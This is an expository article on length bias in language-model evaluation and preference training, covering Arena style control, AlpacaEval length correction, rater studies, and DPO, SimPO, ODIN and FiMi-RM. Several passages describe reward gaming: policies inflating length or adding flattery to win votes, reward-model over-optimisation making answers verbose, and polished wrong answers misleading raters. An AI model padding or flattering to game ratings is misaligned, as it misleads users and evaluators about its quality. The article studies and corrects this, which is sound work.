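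The special version fell from second place to fifth with style control on, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. The operators then added the released version to the ranking, where it came 32nd, according to an April 11 post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

People cast all of these votes, so the case shows that developers can tune a model to human voters as well as to model judges. Style control may catch little of this tuning. Controlling for length and three kinds of formatting lowered the model's rank by three places, and the released model ranked another 27 places down. The two versions were different models, so some of that gap may reflect better answers. But tuning for votes can also change a model's tone, enthusiasm or willingness to agree, and the four features measure none of these.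 Arena later developed a control for sentiment but warned that its analysis "remains observational".

The operators also changed their rules. As of April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* limits the leaderboard to models that are generally available to the public. This prevents a company from advertising the rank of a model the public can't use, but it can still tune its public model to win votes.

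### When length carries part of the benefit

A length-corrected win rate is easy to interpret if extra length is only padding. But if longer answers win because they contain more useful information, the correction removes credit for that information as well as for the padding.

A *mediator* is a variable that carries part of the effect of one thing on another. Length is a mediator here because a model's identity affects the length of its answers, and length affects the verdict. Dubois and colleagues consider it an undesirable one, so they want the *controlled direct effect*, the effect of switching from the baseline to the model while length stays fixed. But useful content also takes words, and in this regression, as in the one on Reddit summaries, the value of that content is attributed to length.

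Suppose a system adds a useful 50-word warning to half of its answers. Its answers are otherwise as good and as long as its rival's. Raters care about the warning but not about length, so they choose the system 80% of the time when the warning is there and 50% when it isn't, or 65% overall. In the regression, the whole advantage coincides with the extra 50 words, so the length-controlled win rate is 50%.

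If the warning were replaced with 50 words of flattery that swayed raters just as much, the lengths, the votes and the corrected figure would all stay the same. A developer who wants to reward useful content and ignore padding would want 65% for the warning and 50% for the flattery, but the regression can't distinguish the two cases.

LMSYS acknowledges this problem, giving the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps can make an answer both longer and more often correct. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* splits the win rate into *desirability* and *information mass*. Desirability covers qualities such as correctness and consistency and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in an answer, which does depend on length. In controlled experiments with model judges, length affected the verdicts through information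 mass. To the extent that this is true, holding length fixed also partly fixes the amount of information, which the judge was rewarding.

Human voters may likewise have good reasons to choose longer answers. In *Beyond "Just Style"*, Lambert describes Starling Beta, a 2024 chatbot that moved up ten places on the Arena after preference training. Its answers grew longer, but he thinks they did so in a way that helped the raters. He also argues that length corrections in automatic benchmarks reduce the incentive to win by "chattiness" and give useful models with shorter answers a chance.

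Scale AI's treatment of loading time raises the same problem with a different variable. Its users preferred answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they associated the wait with more careful thought. Controlling for loading time moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from 2nd to 7th. But thinking takes time, and the versions with extended thinking beat the ordinary ones on harder prompts. The correction was right if the wait only impressed users, but it removed some of the benefit of thinking if the extra time produced better answers.

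The raw and corrected win rates are therefore useful for different purposes. Someone choosing a chatbot will read its answers at their actual length, so the raw human win rate is closer to what that person needs to know. A developer who suspects that training has only made answers longer will learn more from the corrected rate. When the extra words are part content and part padding, and raters reward both, the win rate with only the padding removed lies between the two, or between 57% and 70% in the opening example.

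### When two systems' lengths barely overlap

A length-controlled win rate is most reliable when the two systems often write equally long answers, because the votes on those pairs directly measure preference at equal length. If one system nearly always writes much more, the estimate depends on extrapolation.

Suppose that a model's answers are always at least twice as long as its rival's. The model wins 70% of 200 comparisons at twice the length and 80% of another 200 at four times the length. Extending this trend back to equal length gives a win rate of 58%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 40% to 73%, so we can't tell which model would win. The interval also assumes that every doubling of length has the same effect. If raters reward the first doubling much more than the second, the true win rate could be well below 58%, and collecting more votes on the same kinds of pairs would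 not reveal the error.

Sorting the pairs by length does not solve this. Singhal and colleagues had the same problem when few of their length buckets held answers from both before and after training. One proposal for AlpacaEval was a *length-balanced* win rate, which averages a model's win rate when its answer is longer than the baseline's and its win rate when its answer is shorter. If a model writes the shorter answer on only ten of the 805 instructions, each of those ten verdicts moves its final score by five percentage points.

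A developer could also exploit the extrapolation. Dubois and colleagues took GPT-4's answers and cut nearly all of them to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but without further protection the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. Almost all the losing answers were very short, so the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted many wins at equal length.

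The published version of the metric includes a mild penalty on large values of φ, so the regression attributes poor results first to the model's general weakness. The penalty reduced the manipulated score to 12.2% and had almost no effect on ordinary models. That score is still more than three times the raw rate, but the length-balanced win rate did far worse, rising 40.8 points under the same attack.

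The Arena's shared coefficient helps with the lack of overlap because it can correct for a model that always writes long answers by using data from models whose lengths vary more, as in the regression on Reddit summaries. But a model whose extra words add useful detail gets the same deduction as one whose extra words are padding.

Changing the answers would give better evidence than adjusting the votes afterwards. LMSYS hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. A simpler option is to ask both systems for answers of the same length, much as Nov, Singh and Mann asked ChatGPT to match the word counts of human health providers. Raters would then judge what each system can do with the same number of words, although a system that normally writes more may do worse under that limit than in ordinary use.

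## Do writers say too little, or do raters reward too much?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an answer of L hundred words is worth 10 ln L to its reader. Another 100 words then add about 10/L, which shrinks as the answer gets longer. If every 100 words take someone an effort of c to type or read, the best length for that person is L = 10/c, where the gain equals the effort. A writer with c = 5 stops at 200 words, a reader with c = 2 wants 500, and a rater who only skims has c = 1 and picks 1,000.

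| Person | Cost of 100 words | Chosen length | Value to the reader, minus the cost of reading |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Writer | 5 | 200 words | 2.9 |
| Reader | 2 | 500 words | 6.1 |
| Skimming rater | 1 | 1,000 words | 3.0 |

The writer's answer is too short for the reader and the rater's choice is too long, and each error loses the reader about half the possible benefit. We can't tell from a single vote for the longer answer whether the writer said too little or the rater rewarded too much. Even the careful reader should choose 800 words over 200 (4.8 against 2.9), although 800 is well past the ideal.

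Some people think writers say too little because writing is slow, and that raters merely ask for what was left out. They point to the step from 200 words to 500. Others think raters reward too much, and point to the step from 500 to 1,000, where a rater who never has to use the answer barely penalizes extra words. Both can be right, as when patients found physicians' answers about weight-loss surgery too short and a model's slightly too long.

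Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained reward models on Anthropic's comparisons and fitted a flexible curve to the relation between answer length and score. Scores rose steeply with length among short answers, levelled off among longer ones, and in some cases dipped slightly for the longest. The curve combines the raters' preferences with the reward models' errors, so it doesn't show what length is ideal.

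### The case that writers stop too soon

When labelers improved existing summaries for Stiennon and colleagues, about three-quarters of their edits made the summary longer. This suggests that people don't write short answers because they think short answers are best, since they should then also cut words when they edit. Adding a clause to someone else's summary takes less effort than writing a new summary, so the edits may be closer to what people would write if writing were easy.

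Developers can also make writing easier. OpenAI (2022) reported in its announcement of ChatGPT that its trainers could see a model's suggestions while writing demonstration conversations. If the effort of writing in the illustration fell from 5 to 2, the writer would go from 200 words to 500. OpenAI did not publish the lengths of answers with and without suggestions, so we don't know whether the suggestions led its trainers to write more.

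Expert judgments also support the view that longer answers tend to be better. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired specialists in seven fields to judge pairs of answers to questions from Reddit. Some pairs included a popular human answer and one from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, while others had two human answers. The specialists chose the longer answer in 68% of 129 pairs. Non-specialists in four sets of comparisons from earlier research chose the longer answer between 48% and 61% of the time.

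If raters favoured length because they skimmed or didn't know the subject, specialists who spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question should have favoured it less. The specialists gave different reasons for their choices from the crowdworkers who judged WebGPT's answers. Xu and colleagues compared 50 written justifications from each group. The specialists mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the crowdworkers 20 times. Specialists based their choice on completeness in 12 cases and crowdworkers in six. The crowdworkers more often cited conciseness or specific details.

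One question was why people go bald on top of the head but keep hair on the sides. The specialist preferred GPT-3's answer because it gave two causes and the human answer gave only one, but noted that both had missed genetics. A rater who knows the subject can see what an answer leaves out, and so tends to rate short answers lower.

The specialists and crowdworkers judged different questions and answers, so the comparison between them is loose. Specialists preferred GPT-3's answers 90% of the time in economics and law but only 24% of the time in history, where the human answers averaged 356 words, the longest of any field. That fits a preference for fuller answers, whoever writes them. But the history questions were also the most complex, and GPT-3 may have answered them badly.

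### Is information what raters reward?

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, which traces the effect of length to the information in longer answers, Hu, Song and colleagues assume that the quality of an answer z to an instruction x is proportional to a sum,

Q(z | x) ∝ D(z | x) + H(z | x),

where D is desirability and H is information mass. They measure H by conditional entropy, which is roughly how much the answer contains that the instruction doesn't already determine.

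To test this, they gave GPT-4 different prompts for AlpacaEval's 805 instructions and had GPT-4 compare the results with its standard answers. One set of answers repeated each standard answer three times, which added length but no information, and won less than half the time. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost, even though their information mass was close to that of the standard answers. Detailed answers beat the standard ones, and concise answers lost.

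The researchers then asked 25 people who work in the technology industry, all with expertise in language models, to judge some of the same comparisons. These are the win rates they gave GPT-4's answers, first against the standard answers and then against answers from the same 200-word length range:

| Instruction to GPT-4 | Against standard answers | Against answers in the same length range |
|---|---:|---:|
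| Be concise | 10.8% | 29.6% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 58.9% |

Detailed answers kept about half of their lead when the competing answer was in the same length range. The concise answers' poor result is harder to interpret because the lowest range runs from 0 to 200 words. Competing answers in that range averaged 146 words, so the concise answers may still have been much shorter.

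To see whether judges prefer more words without limit, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write answers in five length ranges and compared each set with the standard answers, which averaged 364 words:

| Average length (words) | Win rate, judged by GPT-4 |
|---:|---:|
| 146 | 20.7% |
| 355 | 47.3% |
| 541 | 62.6% |
| 708 | 71.2% |
| 913 | 67.0% |

Information mass rose across the five ranges, but more and more slowly. The researchers attribute the drop at the end to lower desirability, for example because very long answers are less consistent. A model made these judgments, and people might prefer a length well under 700 words.

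The experiments give good evidence that adding length without information doesn't make an answer win, at least when the repetition is as obvious as three copies of one answer. They give weaker evidence that the information raters reward is useful. The answers full of unrelated details had a normal information mass, so the measure counts facts the reader has no use for. Hu and colleagues also don't measure desirability separately from the judges' verdicts, so whenever a long answer loses, they can say it was less desirable. This makes the theory hard to refute.

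Some developers have treated the preference for length as legitimate and built it into training. Nguyen, Nghiem and colleagues (2022), in *Make The Most of Prior Data*, trained a reward model to rank a longer machine-written summary of a document above a shorter one. They did this because summarisation systems often wrote too little, and they cited earlier research in which people found longer summaries clearer and more informative. The rule makes sense for a system that writes less than readers want, but it doesn't specify when a summary is long enough.

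### What raters earn and what they are asked to do

Paying raters by the question gives them a reason to hurry. Xu and colleagues paid $3.25 per question, which works out to $6.50 an hour at the slowest pace the specialists reported and $13 at the fastest. Annotators for *LFQA-E* (2024), a benchmark for judging long answers, received $2 for a question with four to six comparisons, or 33 to 50 cents per comparison.

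Other projects give raters more reason to read closely. The experts who ranked long research reports for *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) earned an average of $31 an hour and had to read each report individually before ranking them. In a separate task, they flagged irrelevant passages as they read, which makes padding harder to overlook. None of these projects varied the pay, so they don't show how much pay or haste changes the length raters prefer.

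More time alone may not make people's judgments much more accurate. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), the correlation between time spent judging claims and accuracy was only 0.10. People may spend longer on claims they find difficult, though, so the low correlation doesn't rule out a benefit from extra time.

Raters' instructions also affect how much they reward length. LFQA-E's annotators first extracted the key information from a reference answer and then chose the "more informative and complete answer". An annotator who follows that instruction will favour a longer answer whenever the extra words add relevant content, even if a user would have been satisfied with a shorter one. The experts in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* were told to use their own preferences instead.

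A third approach is to record length without deciding whether it is good. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), raters place each answer on a five-point scale from succinct to verbose, relative to what the prompt calls for. An answer can get the most verbose score because it is repetitive or because it has "rich and insightful detail". With separate scores for length and quality, a developer can check whether raters liked long answers in general or only the good ones.

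Published figures on demonstration writers' pay per answer are harder to find. A writer paid a fixed amount per answer has the same reason to hurry as a rater, but hurrying makes the writer's answers shorter, while it may lead the rater to prefer longer ones.

### The same raters can favour long or short summaries

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, show how much the rating task itself can matter. They took 100 news articles and the summaries that 12 systems had written of each, and asked one pool of crowdworkers to judge them in four ways. The table gives the correlation, across the 12 systems, between average score and average length:

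| What the raters did | Correlation with length |
|---|---:|
| Scored the summary without seeing the article | 0.83 |
| Scored how well the summary covered the article | 0.88 |
| Scored how similar the summary was to a human-written one | −0.55 |
| Looked for facts from the human-written summary, with a penalty for extra length | −0.30 |

Across systems, scores from raters who had seen the article correlated at 0.93 with scores from raters who hadn't. Raters who hadn't seen the article can't have been checking whether a summary covered it. Liu and colleagues also looked at four individual annotators. An annotator's scores with the article correlated at 0.40 with the same person's scores without it, but at only 0.19 with other people's scores with the article. A general liking for certain summaries evidently influenced the scores more than a shared view of what the article required.

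The results for GPT-3 depended just as much on the task. Its summaries got the highest average score for covering the article (3.76 out of 5) and the lowest for similarity to the human-written summary (2.74). The human-written summaries scored only 2.94 for coverage.

The two negative correlations don't show that shorter summaries were better, so they are weaker evidence against the raters than they appear. The human-written summaries averaged 55 words and every system wrote more than that, so a similarity score penalises the extra material whether or not it is useful. The fact-matching score includes a length penalty, which the researchers chose specifically to remove the correlation with length.

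Without that penalty, the published averages for the 12 systems give a correlation of about 0.76 between length and the share of the human summary's facts that a system included. Longer summaries tended to contain more of what the human writers had thought important, so raters who hadn't seen the article would usually have been right to guess this, even though they couldn't verify any of the facts.

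### The case that raters reward appearances

When OpenAI announced ChatGPT, it acknowledged that the model was often too verbose. It attributed this to over-optimisation of the reward model and to the fact that "trainers prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive". The statement is somewhat credible because OpenAI had the data and no obvious reason to criticise its own trainers. But OpenAI gave no numbers, and answers that look comprehensive often are comprehensive, so the trainers' preference may have been partly justified.

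Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, examined what happens when a comprehensive-looking answer is wrong. They put 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, to the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. They labelled 52% of its answers as containing incorrect information and 77% as containing redundant, irrelevant or unnecessary material. Its answers averaged 266 tokens, compared with 214 for the accepted human answers.

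Twelve programmers, 11 of them students, then compared ChatGPT's answers with the human ones. They had 20 minutes, could run code and search the web, and got through about five questions each. They preferred the human answer 65% of the time and ChatGPT's 35%. Of the ChatGPT answers they preferred, 77% were incorrect. When an answer was wrong, they failed to notice 39% of the time. Seven of the 12 blamed ChatGPT's logical explanations and comprehensive, readable solutions for this.

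The 77% is less striking than it seems, because the researchers had chosen eight questions of which ChatGPT got five wrong. If participants had ignored correctness when they picked ChatGPT's answers, about 63% of those picks would have been incorrect. A preference for correct answers should have brought the figure below 63%, but there is no sign that it did.

Overall, the participants rated the human answers as more correct, concise and useful than ChatGPT's, and about as comprehensive. ChatGPT's answers were politer and more formal, which some participants gave as a reason for choosing them. The study is therefore better evidence that readers miss errors in polished answers than that they overvalue length.

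*An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance* (2023) made a similar comparison and reached the opposite result. Its researchers compared answers to 130 Stack Overflow questions and preferred ChatGPT's for 97, mostly because they were more readable, comprehensive and informative. They noticed no fundamentally wrong answers from either source. Kabir and colleagues, who found errors in half of ChatGPT's answers, spent about 216 hours labeling 517 answers, or 25 minutes each. The two studies used different questions and different thresholds for calling an answer wrong, but part of the disagreement may come from how carefully each team checked the answers.

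Other experiments suggest why raters might favor a longer answer even when it isn't better. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people were more confident in a model's answer when its explanation was longer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers from a model.

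*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found a similar mismatch. When 28 people saw GPT-4's explanations, their confidence in predicting its behaviour rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. None of these three studies asked people to choose between a long and a short answer, but a rater who feels surer of an answer is probably more inclined to choose it.

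### Length as a sign of effort

A rater who uses length as a shortcut for judging quality may be relying on a habit that works well with human writing. *On the peer review reports* (2023) found that papers with longer peer reviews tended to be cited more, perhaps because careful reviewers write more and improve the papers more. The reviews came from a database that may not be representative, so the link could be weaker elsewhere.

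Feedback on students' work shows a similar but weaker pattern. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), longer feedback scored slightly higher for quality. But the teaching assistant who wrote the most scored below a language model, and another who wrote fairly briefly scored near the top.

People have to work for every extra sentence, so a long answer from a person is some evidence of care. A language model can write 1,000 words almost as easily as 200, so the length of its answer is much weaker evidence. Raters who learned from human writing to treat length as a sign of care would then overrate long answers from models without being careless or unreasonable.

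### Preferred length varies with the question and the person

The right length depends on how much there is to say. If an answer to a simple question is worth 2 ln L instead of 10 ln L, the writer in the illustration stops at 40 words, the reader wants 100 and the skimming rater picks 200. The rater's choice is still twice the reader's ideal, but all three answers are a fifth as long as before. Borisov and colleagues cite research in which people likewise preferred simple explanations for simple events and more complex ones only when the subject required them.

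In one example from Hu and colleagues, the instruction was to decide whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4, acting as the judge, chose an answer of more than 500 words over a much shorter one that people preferred. Models also don't always adjust to the question when they write answers. In Kabir and colleagues' labels, ChatGPT included unnecessary material in 60% of its answers to debugging questions, but in 87% for how-to questions and 84% for conceptual ones, where it tended to add definitions and step-by-step descriptions.

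People also differ in how their ratings vary with length. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied ratings collected in late 2023 from 1,396 people in 35 countries. Participants opened each conversation with a prompt that went to as many as four models and scored every answer from 1 to 100. The researchers estimated how strongly each participant's scores rose or fell with length and found stable differences between people.

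Before the conversations, participants rated the importance of seven qualities, such as factuality, creativity and helpfulness. The relative importance they gave these qualities did not predict how much weight they put on length. But participants who wrote that an answer should be shorter gave length less weight in their ratings, even when the comment came from an earlier conversation, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more.

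Requests for longer or more detailed answers were more common than requests for shorter ones (24% against 7%). But the median answer had only 57 words, so many people who asked for more may have wanted something longer than that, but not a long answer. The percentages could be quite different for models that routinely write several hundred words.

If tastes differ this much, the average vote can be a poor guide. In the illustration, a person with a reading burden of 4 wants 250 words, while a person with a reading burden of 1 wants 1,000, even after reading every word. Neither is mistaken, and no single length suits both. A reward model trained on their pooled votes would fit the disagreement as noise.

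But it is difficult to learn each person's taste from ratings. Participants had a median of only six conversations. Personal information improved Chen and colleagues' predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what people have in common improved them by 1.11 points. Asking users directly whether they want shorter answers may work better than inferring it from a few votes.

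### Equal content at different lengths

Raters can reward length even when it adds no content. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) tested this in a randomised trial, using ten reviews of ten papers and a longer version of each review with the same underlying content. Evaluators gave the longer versions higher scores for quality, despite having experience of academic reviewing.

By contrast, participants in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study of edited chatbot answers mostly chose the shorter version. One difference is that they saw both versions side by side, which makes it easy to notice that the longer one adds little. In the peer-review trial, each evaluator saw only one version of a review. In ordinary preference comparisons, the rater sees two answers, but they usually differ in content, so the rater could mistake padding for extra substance.

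*AudioJudge* (2025) tested model judges on pairs of spoken answers that human raters had scored as ties, where one transcript was at least five tokens longer than the other. Every model judge tended to prefer the longer answer. The human raters had no preference in these pairs, so the models favored length more than people did.

The padded and incomplete pairs that *Judging the Judges* used for model judges would work equally well with human raters. A rater who picks the complete answers but not the padded ones wants content, while one who picks the longer answer in both sets is rewarding length. The share of padded answers chosen measures how much the rater rewards length.

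### Judgments after use

Raters usually judge an answer without having to use it. Extra words may get in the way for someone who has to learn from the answer or act on it. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) examined what students wrote after a reply from an AI tutor. Each additional 100 words in the reply was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student showed understanding and about 10% higher odds of renewed confusion. Concrete elaboration was associated with better understanding, even after the researchers accounted for length.

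This is close to the distinction between detail and verbosity, but the tutor may have written more for students who were already struggling, so the study can't show whether shorter replies would have helped them.

People can like long answers to health questions and still miss something important in them. In one part of *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 11 participants used an AI system that gave long answers and asked clarifying questions. They tended to scan the answers for relevant parts, and only one of ten directly answered the system's questions. Some had not noticed the questions, and others did not think they mattered. Yet when the researchers asked about length, participants tended to say they valued the longer, more comprehensive answers. A preference rating would have recorded their satisfaction but not the missed questions.

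Long replies may also cause problems later in a conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), simulated users gave a model their instructions piece by piece. On five of six tasks, models did worse in conversations where their replies were longer. The researchers suspect that longer replies contain more assumptions, which lead to mistakes in later turns. A rater who judges only the first reply does not see these later problems.

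An experiment could test directly whether raters overvalue length. People would choose between a long and a short answer, complete a task using one of the two at random, and then choose again. If many switched to the shorter answer, whichever one they had used, then they had at first overestimated how useful the extra words were to them. If they kept choosing the longer answer and also did better with it, their original preference would look sound.

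### The same people writing and rating

InstructGPT's contractors and ChatGPT's trainers both wrote demonstrations and ranked answers, but OpenAI's published accounts don't compare the length of each person's demonstrations with the length of the answers that person ranked highest. Any gap in such a comparison would come from differences between the tasks rather than between people.

Each participant could write an answer, then return some weeks later to choose among answers of 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 words to the same question. Half the writers would have a model's suggestions to work from, and half the raters would have to answer questions about the content before choosing. All would be paid by the hour. Suppose that, without these changes, participants write 200 words but prefer answers of 1,000. Help with writing could raise the first figure towards 500, and careful reading could lower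 the second towards 500. The sizes of the two changes would measure how much of the gap comes from each side. If the demonstrations lengthened but raters still chose 1,000 words after reading carefully, skimming could not explain their taste for long answers.

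## How do training methods take length out of the reward?

The reward in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy directly on comparisons, is a sum over tokens, so a longer answer can score higher even if its average reward per token is lower. For example, a 300-token answer that averages 0.01 per token scores 3, while a 100-token answer that averages 0.02 scores 2. Using the average instead of the sum would rank the shorter answer higher.

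Developers can correct for length in the DPO sum, in a separate reward model, or in the reinforcement learning that follows. Singhal and colleagues got mixed results from the simplest corrections, length balancing and a fixed penalty per token. Most later methods are more selective.

### A price per token in DPO

DPO gets its reward by solving the formula for the optimal policy for r. The result is β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that is the same for both answers in a comparison, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model. Training therefore minimises

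−log σ(β log(π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x))),

where y⁺ is the chosen answer and y⁻ the rejected one. The log probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so this implicit reward is a sum too. In the opening example, the 300-token answer leads by one point, and the model would predict that raters choose it 73% of the time.

DPO can train a model to write longer answers than those in its data, even though DPO doesn't generate new answers during training. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on the Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's dialogues. Chosen summaries averaged 37.9 tokens and rejected ones 35.2; in the dialogues the averages were 79.6 and 75.7. The trained models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data.

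To find the cause, the researchers compared the implicit reward with answer length. The two had little or no correlation on the dataset's answers, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward on answers the trained policies wrote. The dataset contained few answers as long as these, so its comparisons gave DPO little chance to correct its scores for them.

Park and colleagues add a price α for each token to the policy's objective:

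maximise E[r(x, y) − α|y|] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where |y| is the answer's length in tokens. Solving for the reward as before adds α(|y⁺| − |y⁻|) inside the σ of the DPO loss. If the chosen answer is longer, this term already accounts for part of the choice, and the policy learns less from the pair. If the chosen answer is shorter, the policy learns more. With α at 0.01, one of the values used for the dialogues, a chosen answer that is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one gets a weight of 0.38 at the start of training, and one that is 50 tokens shorter gets 0.62. Ordinary DPO gives both a weight of 0.50.

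Raising β also shortens answers, but it limits every other change to the policy. Park and colleagues compared models with the length term to models with a high β that wrote answers of the same average length. With GPT-4 as the judge, the models with the length term had win rates up to about 20% higher on dialogues and 15% higher on summaries. They had also moved further from the reference policy, so the term had limited length while allowing the policy to change in other ways.

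Compared with ordinary DPO, the length term slightly raised win rates on dialogues and slightly lowered them on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. GPT-4 tends to rate long answers higher, so achieving similar win rates with much shorter answers is a good result, although it comes from one small model.

The length term also let the model keep improving for longer. On the dialogues, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of the SFT model's answers within the first tenth of a pass through the data, and its win rate peaked at that point. The model with the length term improved for two passes and finished with a higher win rate and answers about half as long. Park and colleagues suspect that ordinary DPO learns to write more and then fails to pick up subtler features. But the underlying problem remained, because the implicit reward still rose with length on the policy's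 own answers even with the length term.

### Averages instead of sums

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, use length normalization. Their reward is the average log probability of an answer's tokens, multiplied by a constant:

r(x, y) = (β/|y|) · log π(y | x).

There is no reference policy, and the loss asks the chosen answer to lead by at least a fixed margin.

Without the division by length, this reward would start out favouring short answers, because log probabilities are never positive and each extra token lowers the sum. If each token has a log probability of −1, a 100-token answer scores −100 and a 150-token answer scores −150. With averages, both start at −1. With sums, when raters have chosen the longer answer, training has to make its tokens much more probable before it scores higher than the shorter one. Meng and colleagues argue that this inflates the probability of long sequences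 in general. DPO partly avoids the problem because the reference policy also gives long answers low probabilities, which partly cancel in the ratio.

When the researchers removed the division by length, the model wrote long, repetitive answers. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 21.5% to 11.9% for one version of Mistral 7B and from 32.1% to 19.1% for another. They also compared SimPO with ordinary DPO and with Park and colleagues' length term, tuning the settings of each method:

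| Method | Mistral 7B, base | Mistral 7B, instruct | Llama 3 8B, base | Llama 3 8B, instruct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 40.3% |
| DPO with length term | 17.4% | 27.3% | 17.6% | 41.1% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% |

The length term made little difference in three of the four settings, while SimPO scored 3.8 to 6.4 points higher than DPO. Shorter answers can't explain much of that gain. On the instruct version of Llama 3, SimPO's answers averaged 1,825 characters, DPO's 1,837, and the original model's 1,899.

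Meng and colleagues also measured the rank correlation between an answer's length and its average log probability. It was 0.82 for SimPO without length normalization, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. Yet DPO's answers were about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter, so this correlation is a poor predictor of how much a model will write.

### A second head that absorbs length

AlpacaEval's correction fits a length term alongside everything else and then sets it to zero. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, do something similar inside the reward model. Theirs has two outputs, or *heads*, which read the same internal representation of an answer. During training, the sum of a quality score r_Q and a length score r_L has to predict the raters' choices. A second loss,

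|ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length),

where ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers, pushes the quality score towards zero correlation with length and the length score towards perfect correlation. A third loss keeps the weights of the two heads at right angles, so that they read different features. The developers then discard the length head and use only r_Q in reinforcement learning.

The researchers trained this model on about 22,000 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. The rank correlation between reward and length (Kendall's τ) fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out comparisons fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

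Eight college students then compared answers from policies trained with *ODIN*'s reward to answers from policies trained with an ordinary reward and a length penalty. In each comparison, the two policies' answers had about the same average length. The students preferred *ODIN*'s answers at all three lengths tested, and by a wider margin at the longer ones. They had instructions to consider "efficiency and brevity", so people without those instructions might have chosen differently.

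*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) likewise regularises the reward model during training, and reports better results than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty.

### A curve instead of a straight line

A correlation measures how well a straight line fits, but the curve that Zhao and colleagues fitted to their reward models' scores levels off after about 100 tokens. If a score rose by one point over the first 100 tokens and by 0.2 over the next 200, a penalty of 0.01 per token would cancel the first rise but subtract two points over the next 200 tokens, ten times the second rise.

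Their method, FiMi-RM, has three stages:

1. Train an ordinary reward model, length bias included.
2. Train a small network that sees only an answer's length, so that its output correlates as strongly as possible with the reward model's score. This output traces the curve.
3. Train the reward model further on the comparisons, with a penalty on any correlation between its scores and the curve. The two models take turns, eight steps at a time, so that the curve keeps up with the changing reward.

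The accuracy figures in both papers show how much preference for length remains. They separate pairs in which raters chose the longer answer from pairs in which they chose the shorter one, which makes it possible to calculate how often each reward model picks the longer answer. For Zhao and colleagues, the table uses the models built on Qwen2.5-7B:

| Comparisons | Reward model | Accuracy, longer answer chosen | Accuracy, shorter answer chosen | Picks the longer answer |
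|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAssistant | Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% | 78% |
| OpenAssistant | ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% | 73% |
| Anthropic | Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 65% |
| Anthropic | ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 63% |
| Anthropic | FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 57% |

Raters picked the longer answer 66% of the time on OpenAssistant and 58% on Anthropic's data. *ODIN* therefore still picked the longer answer more often than the raters did, even though its scores had almost no correlation with length. One possible reason is that a batch mixes answers to many prompts, so a reward can be unrelated to length across the batch and still favour the longer answer within a pair. FiMi-RM picked the longer answer about as often as the raters, though not always in the same pairs.

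Zhao and colleagues used each reward model to relabel 8,000 comparisons and trained policies on them with DPO. With FiMi-RM, the average answer fell from 254 tokens to 174, and the length-controlled win rate against the SFT model rose from 58.6% to 62.2%. *ODIN*'s policy had a win rate of 58.9% and averaged 244 tokens. The researchers acknowledge that people may want longer answers in some cases, so zero correlation with length may be the wrong target. Fein and colleagues also found signs of overcorrection among reward models that developers had trained to have no length bias.

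### Calibration after training

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, leave the reward model as it is and correct its scores afterwards. They assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length:

r(x, y) = r*(x, y) + b(|y|).

They also assume that long and short answers are equally good on average, which would mean that any trend in the average score as length increases is bias. They estimate the bias at each length with *locally weighted regression*, which fits a line through the scores of answers of similar length and gives more weight to those closest in length.

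Suppose answers of about 500 characters score 1.0 on average and answers of about 1,500 characters score 1.8. A short answer with a score of 1.5 is 0.5 above the average for its length, and a long answer with a score of 2.0 is only 0.2 above. Calibration therefore ranks the short answer higher, even though its raw score is lower.

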